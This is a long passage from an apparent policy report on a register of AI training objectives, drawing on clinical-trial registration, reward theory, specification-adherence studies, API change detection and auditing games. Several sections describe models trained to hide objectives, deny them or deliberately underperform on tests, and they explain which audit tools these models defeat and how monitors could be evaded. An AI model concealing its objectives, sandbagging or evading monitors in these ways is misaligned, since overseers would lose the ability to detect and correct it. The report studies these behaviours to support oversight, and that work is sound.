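There is more direct evidence that publicity can get missing results posted. In 2019, UAEM published a report on 40 leading US research universities and contacted them about their records. It found that 27 were breaking the reporting rules and that 140 trials, or 31 per cent, had no posted results. When it checked again in 2021, compliance had risen sharply. Columbia University's rate had gone from 16.7 to 100 per cent, and Northwestern University's from 30 to 100 per cent.

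UAEM ran this campaign and chose these two examples. Universities also faced other pressure at the time. Two medical researchers had sued the FDA and other agencies in December 2018 over an exemption that let many older trials withhold results. The reporting duty was also new, effectively applying only to results due after January 2018, so some universities may simply have been learning the rules.

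The task was also small. UAEM's figures imply about 450 trials in all, or roughly 11 per university, so a research office could fix its record by filing a handful of overdue reports. Still, it seems very unlikely that two universities would have reached 100 per cent by 2021 if nobody had been watching.

The evidence on pressure from funders is weaker. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, can withhold grants from researchers who do not report. Tidmarsh, who co-authored a study of reporting before and after the clarified rules of 2017, says reporting improved particularly among NIH-funded trials. But according to UAEM, the NIH has withheld money only twice, and a government audit in 2022 found that more than half of the NIH trials it examined had not met the requirements. The possibility of losing a grant may have helped, but reporting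 was still poor.

### What the successful cases had in common

Exposure worked best when outsiders could confirm a breach quickly. Anyone can look up a trial's completion date, count forward a year and see whether it has results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* does this for trials that appear to fall under the US law. It ranks sponsors by their record and lists how many days each trial is overdue. It may include some trials that the FDA would exempt, but sponsors can easily dispute individual cases. COMPare took far longer to confirm switched outcomes, and editors could still argue about whether a discrepancy mattered.

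Who made the decision also mattered. The FDA had not carried out the trials it wrote to sponsors about. Journal editors had approved the articles that COMPare criticised and also decided whether readers would see the criticism. Goldacre and colleagues suggest publishing online every letter above a basic standard, which would take that decision away from the editors.

Another condition was that compliance had few drawbacks. A university can post an overdue result without explaining why it was late, but a journal that corrects an article has to admit that its reviewers and editors missed something, and an investigator may have to withdraw a claim of success.

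The leading journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials was the most effective sanction in this history, more effective than fines or bad publicity. The journals did not have to prove a violation at a hearing, because investigators came to them wanting to publish. The FDA could do something similar when companies apply to sell a product, and it already requires them to certify that they have met the registry's rules. But according to UAEM, the FDA told members of Congress in 2023 that a failure to report would not prevent it from approving a product.

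For a register of AI objectives, these conditions favour rules that a developer can break only in obvious ways. If every update needed a completed entry, an outsider could find missing entries by comparing the register's dates with those of new snapshots. A regulator or a large customer could refuse a version until its entry was complete. Someone other than the developer would have to decide on complaints and publish them within days, so that the correction reached people while they were still using that version.

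False entries would be much harder to correct than missing ones. If the developer of Tern, the invented chatbot, forgot its May entry, it could file one in an afternoon. To correct a false weight for users' approval, it would have to admit that it had misled its customers for months. Like the journal editors, it would have a strong incentive to reply that the discrepancy made no meaningful difference.

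## Whether an AI objective can be written precisely enough

Editors at *Annals* told COMPare that early registry entries were often too vague to rely on. An AI developer could say the same about its entry if the registered objective were loose enough to fit several models. Supporters and opponents of a registry disagree about whether anyone can write an objective precisely enough to rule out that defence. Medicine is a useful guide because researchers have worked out in detail what a trial outcome must specify before others can check it.

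### What makes a trial outcome checkable

Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, divided a fully specified outcome into five elements. In a trial of a treatment for anxiety, they would be:

1. The *domain*, which is the general subject: anxiety.
2. The *measurement*, which is the instrument: for example, the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale.
3. The *metric*, which is the figure taken from each patient: for example, the change in score since the trial began.
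4. The *method of aggregation*, which turns those figures into a result for each group: for example, the proportion of patients whose score fell by at least half.
5. The *time frame*: for example, twelve weeks after treatment starts.

Each missing element leaves the investigators a choice they can make after seeing the results. If they register only a domain, such as "anxiety", they can pick whichever scale shows an improvement. If they also name the measurement, such as a particular scale, they can still choose the metric, which could be the final score, the change in score or the time until a patient improved. Zarin and colleagues examined 100 primary outcomes as first registered. Thirty-six gave only the domain, 25 added the measurement, 26 added the measurement and the metric, and 13 added the measurement, the metric and the method of aggregation.

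A registry entry can look complete and still leave much unspecified. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, give the example of an outcome entered as the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, "at week 0, 4, 8, and 12". This entry meets the leading journals' registration rules but could fit up to 27 different results.

To write their guidance, Ying's team tried to define all 3,424 outcomes in 225 randomly chosen trials. They revised their rules whenever they found an outcome the rules did not cover, and stopped when new batches of trials required no changes. This suggests that investigators could define nearly any trial outcome precisely, and that vague entries persist mainly because registries and journals accept them.

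### The same elements for an AI objective

The five elements carry over to AI fairly well. The table applies them to two parts of the invented chatbot Tern's objective: the approval signal from May and the launch metric from July.

| Element | Anxiety trial | Tern's approval signal | Tern's launch metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Anxiety | Users' approval | Whether users come back |
| Measurement | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | A program's prediction of whether a user would give a thumbs-up | Visits recorded during the A/B test |
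| Metric | Change in each patient's score | Predicted probability for each answer, from 0 to 1 | Whether each user returned the next day |
| Aggregation | Proportion whose score fell by at least half | 50 per cent of the total reward | Highest share of users returning, among candidates at least as accurate as the May version |
| Time frame | Twelve weeks after treatment starts | The training run for the 11 May version | 1 to 14 July |

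"Return rate" alone would be much too vague. It could mean returning after one, seven or 28 days, among new users, paying users or all users, and the developer could report it as a share of users or an average number of visits. Those options give 18 possible launch metrics, and the developer could choose among them after seeing the test results.

A reward that combines several signals is harder to define than one measurement, but medicine has a similar problem with outcomes that combine several events or scores. Ying and colleagues give the example of how long cancer patients survive without their disease getting worse. Investigators who measure this must state whether deaths from other causes count, how much a tumour has to grow to count as worse, and how often doctors will check. Rheumatologists use a fixed formula to combine tender joints, swollen joints, a blood test and the patient's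 own rating into a disease score, so a weighted sum is simple enough to write down.

AI developers also have to be precise for their own purposes. Shen and colleagues point out in their survey of what regulators would need from AI engineers that every AI system requires someone to turn its goals into exact mathematical terms. For reward signals, at least, the developer already has a precise version in the training settings. If a language model grades the answers, that version includes the grading model and its instructions.

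A precise entry can still be false, and registry staff can catch only obvious errors. Zarin and colleagues explain that staff can reject a mean age of 624 years but cannot tell whether 62.4 is correct.

Unlike a clinical trial, a served model has no final report. The developer replaces it with another version and never has to state what it trained the old one to achieve. Whenever a developer withdraws a snapshot, a register could require it to file a closing statement listing the weights and launch metric it actually used. The statement would be self-reported, but it would force the developer to confirm or contradict its original entry.

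### How a true entry can hide a switch

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot with the following reward, where *w* is the weight on users' approval:

reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × user approval

The model can give a candid reply or a flattering one, and they score as follows:

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Reward at *w* = 0.1 | Reward at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
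| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Training favours the candid reply at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight. The two rewards are equal when 0.80 − 0.40*w* = 0.70 + 0.20*w*, which gives *w* = 1/6. A registry entry that read only "trained on quality and user approval" would be true whether the weight was above or below 1/6. It would have revealed the new signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in April 2025, but not any later increase in that signal's weight.

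The order of two replies flips when the weight *w* equals the gap in quality divided by the sum of the gaps in quality and approval. For the replies in the table, that is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or one-sixth. For the earlier replies to the poor business plan, it was 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or four-ninths. This threshold varies between conversations, so flattery wins in more of them as the developer raises *w*. An entry that gave the weight as "between 10 and 20 per cent" would be too loose, because the winning reply in the table changes within that range.

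As with Tern, an exact weight isn't enough unless the entry also specifies the scale of each score. At *w* = 0.1, doubling every approval score would put the flattering reply ahead, 0.81 to 0.80.

### Changes that leave the best behaviour the same

A developer can also change a reward without changing the ranking of answers. If the developer subtracts 0.2 from the reward for every answer to a medical question, the candid and flattering answers to each question lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. Someone comparing the old and new settings would still see a change.

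Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a much more general version of this. They considered an agent that moves from one state to another and collects a reward at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward in the long run. The developer can give every state a number, called its *potential* and written Φ, and add this bonus to each step:

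bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. This technique, called *potential-based reward shaping*, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever potentials the developer chooses.

Potential-based reward shaping works because the bonuses cancel out. A customer service agent might, for example, receive a reward of 10 for solving a problem and nothing for giving up, with no discounting (γ = 1). To encourage progress, the developer gives the state "problem diagnosed" a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. The agent gains 5 when it reaches a diagnosis and loses 5 when it moves on. Its total is 5 − 5 + 10 = 10 if it then solves the problem and 5 − 5 = 0 if it gives up, the same as without the potentials.

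If the developer gave the agent the bonus of 5 without the matching deduction, the agent could discard its diagnosis, make it again and collect another 5 each time. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, potential-based bonuses and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

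A register that treated every edited number as a change of objective would therefore raise false alarms. But the theorem covers only the best possible behaviour, which real training often doesn't reach, and developers use shaping because it affects how a model learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make the same updates whether they receive shaping bonuses or start with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The reward formula therefore doesn't fully describe training unless the entry also records where training started, which for a chatbot is usually an earlier snapshot of the model.

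### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

If outsiders could work out a model's reward from its behaviour, a precise entry would matter less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, even with unlimited data, the full set of optimal policies reveals only which actions are best in each state. In the example above, an observer who sees that the model always prefers the candid reply can conclude that *w* is below one-sixth, but cannot tell whether it is 0.01 or 0.15.

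A model that sometimes picks the lower-scoring reply reveals more about its objective than one that always picks the higher-scoring reply. Suppose the probability of each choice depends on the gap between the two rewards. With one plausible setting for how strongly the gap affects the choice, the model would give the candid reply 60 per cent of the time at *w* = 0.1 and 31 per cent at *w* = 0.3. An observer who knew that setting and the scores of both replies could work out the weight *w* from how often the model gave each reply. Doubling all the rewards would not affect a model that always picks the higher-scoring reply, but it would make this model pick that reply more often by widening the gaps.

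Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of change cannot be detected even with such a model. One is potential-based shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible consequences of an action while keeping the average the same.

The second kind can matter a great deal after release. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on simulated users, half of whom laugh at a joke while the other half are annoyed. One reward gives 1 for laughter and 0 for annoyance, another gives the reverse, and both give 0.6 for a plain answer. A joke averages 0.5 under either reward, so both train the assistant to give plain answers, and no test on the simulated users could show which reward the developer used. If the developer continues training on real users, nine in ten of whom laugh, a joke averages 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second, so only the assistant trained with the first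 reward learns to tell jokes.

Skalse's team proved that whenever a new environment behaves differently from the old one, two rewards that were indistinguishable in the old environment can diverge by any amount in the new one. The result assumes that the rewards depend on what happens after an action, as a reward based on users' reactions does.

These proofs assume a small, fully known environment and unlimited data, and a chatbot's developer has neither. This makes them more worrying for outsiders, who have less information than the proofs assume. The proofs support registration because they show that some facts about an objective can come only from the developer's records. They also weaken any attempt to prove a breach from behaviour alone.

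### What an entry would have to contain

To be useful, a registry entry would have to give each signal's measurement (including the grading model and its instructions), scale and weight, as well as its name. It would also have to name the snapshot from which training started and give the launch metric with its dates and any threshold.

A registry entry should also state the aim in plain language. Shen and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose developers translate "drive safely" into always giving way, so the car never manages to turn at a busy junction. If the developers then rewrite the reward, a reader with only the formulas would see a change of objective, and would need the stated aim to see that the developers were repairing a bad translation.

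To separate harmless edits from real switches, a registry could also record how the reward ranks a fixed set of answers. An auditor might hold 500 pairs of answers, and the developer would report which answer in each pair gets the higher reward. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every medical answer would leave all the rankings unchanged, whereas raising *w* from 0.1 to 0.3 would reverse the ranking of the pair in the table.

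The rankings would also reveal less than the exact weights. In March, when approval carried 20 per cent of Tern's reward, the flattering reply in the table would have ranked first in its pair, and the candid reply to the business plan would have ranked first in the other. A reader who knew all four replies' scores could infer only that the weight lay between one-sixth and four-ninths. When the weight rose to 50 per cent in May, the business plan pair would have reversed too, and the public would have seen that approval now counted for more.

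The auditor would have to keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly, as with Abraham and Bucknall's reference prompts. Pairs of single replies would miss objectives that affect only long conversations, such as keeping users from leaving.

### Models that break their own specifications

A specification is the most detailed baseline that developers currently publish, but a violation does not by itself show that the objective was switched. Two studies suggest that models commonly depart from their specifications without any switch.

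*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 118 statements taken from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 generated the test prompts, and the study kept 20 for each statement, 2,360 in all. In the main comparison, each company's own model judged whether its answers followed the company's document, which makes it harder for a company to blame a biased judge. Anthropic's models complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

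These percentages don't show how often the models break rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed's team chose prompts to draw out a mixture of good and bad answers. Google's result is also hard to interpret because it relies on rules written for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, and Chan notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to the company's models.

Some violations were arguably good behaviour. OpenAI's specification told models to help prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. In one test, the judges marked several models as non-compliant because they had explained how to perform CPR, advice that could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule.

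For a larger study in *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and several financial regulations. Three language models voted on which obligations an AI system could obey or break in a single response. The final test set covered 397 rules, with four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers.

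They identified hard constraints by words such as "must". On OpenAI's own specification, GPT-4o broke hard constraints in 58 of 160 tests (36.2 per cent), and broke 70.7 per cent of the constraints at least once. On Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none in 88 tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke three in 87. OpenAI's document seems harder to follow, since the two Claude models broke its hard constraints in about 19 per cent of tests.

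Rhodes and Singer tested a version of GPT-4o that was sixteen months older than the specification, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. They therefore also tested GPT-5.5, released four months after the specification. On a smaller set of tests, identical for all the models, GPT-5.5 broke 31.7 per cent of the hard constraints, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o and about 23 per cent for the Claude models, so GPT-4o's age explains at most part of the gap between it and the Claude models.

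The study probably overstates violations. When the researchers turned passages into rules, they sometimes lost an exception, so a model that correctly applied the exception failed the test. They also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models usually obey such rules.

The choice of judge also made a large difference. For the same 40 GPT-4o answers, the violation rates from three different companies' judges were 22.5, 35 and 42.5 per cent. One model's overall compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by 0.22 between judges, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A developer that uses a language model to grade answers during training could shift its reward in the same way by replacing the grader, so a registry entry needs to identify the grader.

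All the models in the second study were fixed snapshots, so their objectives could not have changed between tests. The GPT-4o snapshot also predates the faulty update of April 2025. The violations can come from imperfect training, badly worded rules or strict judges, so a single violation is weak evidence of a switch to another objective. Suppose a model breaks a type of rule in 36 per cent of tests under its registered objective, and in 45 per cent after an undisclosed switch. Someone who put the chance of a switch at 10 per cent should raise that estimate only to about 12 per cent after seeing one violation. A rise in the violation rate between two snapshots would be better evidence, if the prompts and the judge stayed the same.

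### The pressure towards vague specifications

Chan worries that the adherence reports he proposes could make specifications worse, because a company might make its rules vaguer or leave out those its models don't follow reliably. The rule "Never open a reply with praise" is easy to test and easy to break. A developer could replace it with "Be appropriately warm", which is hard to break, and report better adherence without changing the model.

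Current AI specifications are fairly precise and could become much vaguer. In Rhodes and Singer's study, three models classified 68 per cent of the statements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents as testable, compared with 25 per cent of those in financial conduct rules, which mostly impose duties on firms. A human expert checked 18 of the statements the models had rejected from the two AI specifications and considered ten of them testable.

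Small changes in wording could also improve a company's results. Because Rhodes and Singer identified hard constraints by their verbs, changing "must" to "should" would remove a rule from the hard-constraint figures. OpenAI gave a different reason for its October 2026 revision, but the revision also left outsiders with fewer definite rules to test.

Chan replies that developers might still work on difficult behaviours internally and describe them publicly once they succeed. That would help with rules a company sincerely wants its models to follow. It would be less useful for detecting switches, because the public would have no baseline while the company was still changing its training. Chan also concedes that adherence figures are hard to interpret. The difference between 95 and 98 per cent may mean nothing, and a low score may reflect a difficult rule more than a lack of effort.

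Adherence reports could reduce the incentive to be vague. A developer could publish the number of testable rules alongside the percentage its models follow, and run the previous edition's tests on each new model. It could also show how much its results depend on its own choices. Rhodes and Singer did this for their overall score, in which a hard constraint counts 3.3 times as much as a softer rule. When they recalculated the score with other weights, the models' ranking stayed the same at every ratio they tried from 1 to 7. An AI developer could similarly report the range of reward weights over which the same candidate would have won.

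Chan's worry applies less strongly to a register of objectives. An adherence report measures how a model behaves, which its developer can't fully control, so a company that publishes an ambitious specification risks failing to meet it. A register would record what the developer itself does, such as giving approval 20 per cent of the weight. The developer can always make that statement true, even if the model turns out to flatter users. Trial investigators likewise promise to measure deaths at one year, not to prevent them.

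## What outside tests can show about a changed model

Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented chatbot, raises the weight on users' approval in May without updating the register. An outsider who suspects this has to show that the model changed, and then that its objective changed. Cheap tests can now detect very small changes in a model, but they don't show why it changed. Other tests look for the objective itself. They work best when the developer has given testers much more access than a chat window, and even then testers miss a lot.

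### Detecting a change from a single token

Asking a model the same questions every day is an inefficient way to detect a change, because its answers vary even when the model stays the same. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Testers therefore need many answers to distinguish a shift in the probabilities from chance.

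Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, look at the probabilities directly. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with each answer. These *log probabilities* also fluctuate, because a server processes many requests together and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. The method therefore relies on a statistical test:

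1. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities that come back.
2. The tester repeats this to collect a batch of replies, and later collects a second batch of the same size. If a token is missing from a reply, the tester gives it the lowest value in that reply, since it cannot have been likelier than that.
3. For each token, the tester averages the log probabilities within each batch and takes the difference between the two averages. The mean size of these differences, across all tokens, is the test statistic.
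4. The tester pools the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and calculates the statistic again, many times over. This is a *permutation test*. The share of shuffles that produce a statistic at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.90, −1.60 and −2.40 in the first batch, and −1.02, −1.56 and −2.60 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.20, and the statistic is their mean, 0.12. If the model is the same, the batch labels are arbitrary, so shuffling the replies between batches should often produce a statistic at least that large. If only one shuffle in a thousand does, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the batches.

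Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models to find out how small a change the test could detect. They altered the models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. They then compared three methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for testing one *endpoint* (one model as offered by one provider) every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

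| Method | What the tester compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeated exam | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the lower price is the clearer advantage. Log-probability tracking could detect changes as small as a single step of further training, but all three methods had trouble detecting a common, economical kind of training that adjusts the weights much less.

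Model equality testing, which Gao and co-authors introduced in 2025, needs only the text of the answers. It checks whether answers from the same period resemble each other, position by position, more than answers from different periods do. It was poor at detecting these tiny alterations. But because it uses 50 tokens of each answer, it could detect a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a provider shortening its answers at busy times.

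Chauvin and colleagues then used log-probability tracking to test 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to match the published version exactly. The team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody confirmed a particular change, so 37 is an estimate.

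The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make the test harder to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### When a provider returns only text

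*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without log probabilities. It sets the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely token, so a small shift in probabilities usually has no visible effect. The exceptions are prompts, called *border inputs*, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. The model alternates between the two tokens on these prompts, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie.

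Border inputs are fairly easy to find. The tester sends up to a few thousand very short prompts, three times each, and keeps five whose replies did not all begin with the same token. The tester then sends each of the five prompts 50 times to establish a reference. Each later test needs only three answers per prompt.

Fifteen answers, three to each of five prompts, can be enough to detect a change. If the model has not changed and the two tied tokens are equally likely, the chance that a prompt gives the same token all three times is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The chance that all five prompts do this is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. If a change has broken all five ties, all five prompts will do it every time.

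On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The team found border inputs on 78 per cent of the 131 commercial endpoints it searched, whereas 23 per cent offer log probabilities.

The team also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A registry could support outside tests in the same way, with the test showing when a model's answers changed and the dated entry giving the reason.

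### Nine false alarms a year

A monitor that tests an endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a change when there was none, the monitor will produce about nine false alarms a year for that endpoint. Consecutive tests share some of their data, so the false alarms may come in clusters, but the expected number stays the same.

Nine false alarms per endpoint per year are too many because real changes seem to be rare. The 37 suspected changes came from 42.8 years of combined observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms for every real change. If one real change in ten altered the objective, which is only a guess, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would result from a changed objective.

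Testing once a day would reduce the false alarms to about one every three years, but it would detect changes later. In commercial monitoring, both of Chauvin's teams used strict rules instead of a 0.1 per cent threshold. For log-probability tracking, they reported a change only if the statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also passed a fixed minimum. For border inputs, they required the answers to stay close to the reference for at least four days and then differ from it for at least as long. Such rules miss small or brief changes. The altered system prompt that made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025 was too brief to meet the four-day rule.

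Outsiders cannot rely on providers' own labels to detect a changed model. OpenAI's API returns a "system fingerprint", which the company described as identifying the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt under six model names. Requests to each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The most consistent name was a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, and even its most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8 per cent of replies.

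Yet log-probability tracking had found no changes in 2025 at any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, including one of the same GPT-4o snapshots. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that the fingerprint changes mostly because of maintenance that hardly affects the answers. An auditor who treated every new fingerprint as a new model would be investigating constantly. OpenAI's more recent documentation marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

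### Why an alarm does not explain the change

All of these tests measure whether the outputs have shifted, and they react in the same way to very different causes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares samples of a model's answers to fixed prompts over time. In controlled trials, it detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision. This is useful to a business that wants its software to keep working, but someone checking a registry of objectives could get the same alarm when a host lowers precision to save money as when a developer doubles the weight on approval in the model's objective.

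Large changes in quality can also have nothing to do with objectives. Chauvin and Lalanne's team recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Log-probability tracking even raised an alarm at one endpoint over what was probably a superficial change to how the provider's software splits text into tokens. The text of the tokens had changed, but their probabilities had not.

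The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because outside tests can miss a change. Testers send their prompts to an API, while a company's chatbot may add its own system prompt, filters and router. The altered system prompts of 2025 affected the version of Grok on X, so a monitor on xAI's API could have found nothing unusual. A developer could also hide a change by tuning the new version to the test prompts, which would be possible under Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger too. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend disguising test prompts as ordinary traffic from varied accounts and locations.

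A change detector would have added very little when GPT-4o was updated in April 2025, because OpenAI had announced the update itself. Change detection is more useful where a provider has promised that nothing will change, as with a dated snapshot. It could also help to enforce a register. An organisation could monitor a thousand endpoints for $140 to $2,200 a year, or $0.14 to $2.20 each. If an alarm had no matching entry in the register, the organisation could ask for an explanation, but it would still rely on the developer to provide one.

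### Games with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and co-authors used an *auditing game* to test whether auditors can find a model's objective by examining the model. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and four teams tried to work out what it was.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was given its objective. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting model aimed to get high scores from reward models at the user's expense.

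*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed had only API access, whereas a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

This is encouraging for auditors with extensive access, but the training data may have made their task unusually easy. It contained documents that described the biases, which anyone could find with the right search. A change like Tern's in May, which altered only the training settings, would leave no such documents.

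The replication used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden objective was harder to detect with outside tests. In the original game, having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4 per cent. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero once the researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective. Automated questioning also failed to reveal the objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

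Sheshadri and Gupta's team still found a clue in the weights by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. One component became active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to ordinary text about chemistry and machine learning. The team did not run a new game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have understood what the component meant.

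Access to a model's internal activity does not guarantee success either. In the *Auditing games for sandbagging* paper, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Using prompts and probes of the models' internal activity, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. When they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly. The two underperforming models were hiding abilities rather than objectives, but the task was similar, and the auditors had the advantage of knowing that some of the models might be hiding something.

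### AuditBench

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of human players, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, encouraging them to become emotionally attached, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and Ewart's team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training a model on documents that describe the behaviour or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate unrevealing answers or by also penalising confessions, which worked better. Combining these methods gave 56 models.

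The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs, control of the system prompt | 35.5% |
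| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs, control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Outputs, control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | Outputs, control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9% |
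| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the weights, but they required removing the usual chat format or writing text as if the model had said it, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

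The way a model learned its behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and on these models no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that used the weights helped somewhat on the easiest models but slightly reduced success on those with the stronger training.

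Developers rarely train a chatbot on documents announcing a secret aim, so the lower figure may be closer to what an auditor would face. But a real audit could also be easier, because a developer that quietly reweights its reward signals has no particular reason to train the model to deny the change, and current models would probably make better investigators than Haiku 4.5. So the percentages are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how often a real audit would succeed.

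*AuditBench* offers some reassurance about the cases that have worried people most. Its agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models displayed them in everyday answers. Behaviours that depend on who is asking were much harder to find. Some models gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally, and ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When the agent had such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

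An outside test can find a behaviour without identifying the objective behind it. In *AuditBench*, the researchers had planted every behaviour, so an auditor only had to describe the behaviour correctly. An auditor who noticed that Tern encouraged attachment would not know whether its developer had rewarded return visits, rewarded approval and got attachment as a side effect, or chosen the most engaging of several candidates. The proofs by Skalse and colleagues imply that even unlimited observation can leave several rewards possible.

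### Comparing the old model with the new

Someone who can run both the old and the new version can look directly for what training added. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the two models' *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web text, subtracts the old scores from the new ones at each position, and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. The recommended settings cover the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions. The tokens recorded most often give a rough picture of what the new model learned.

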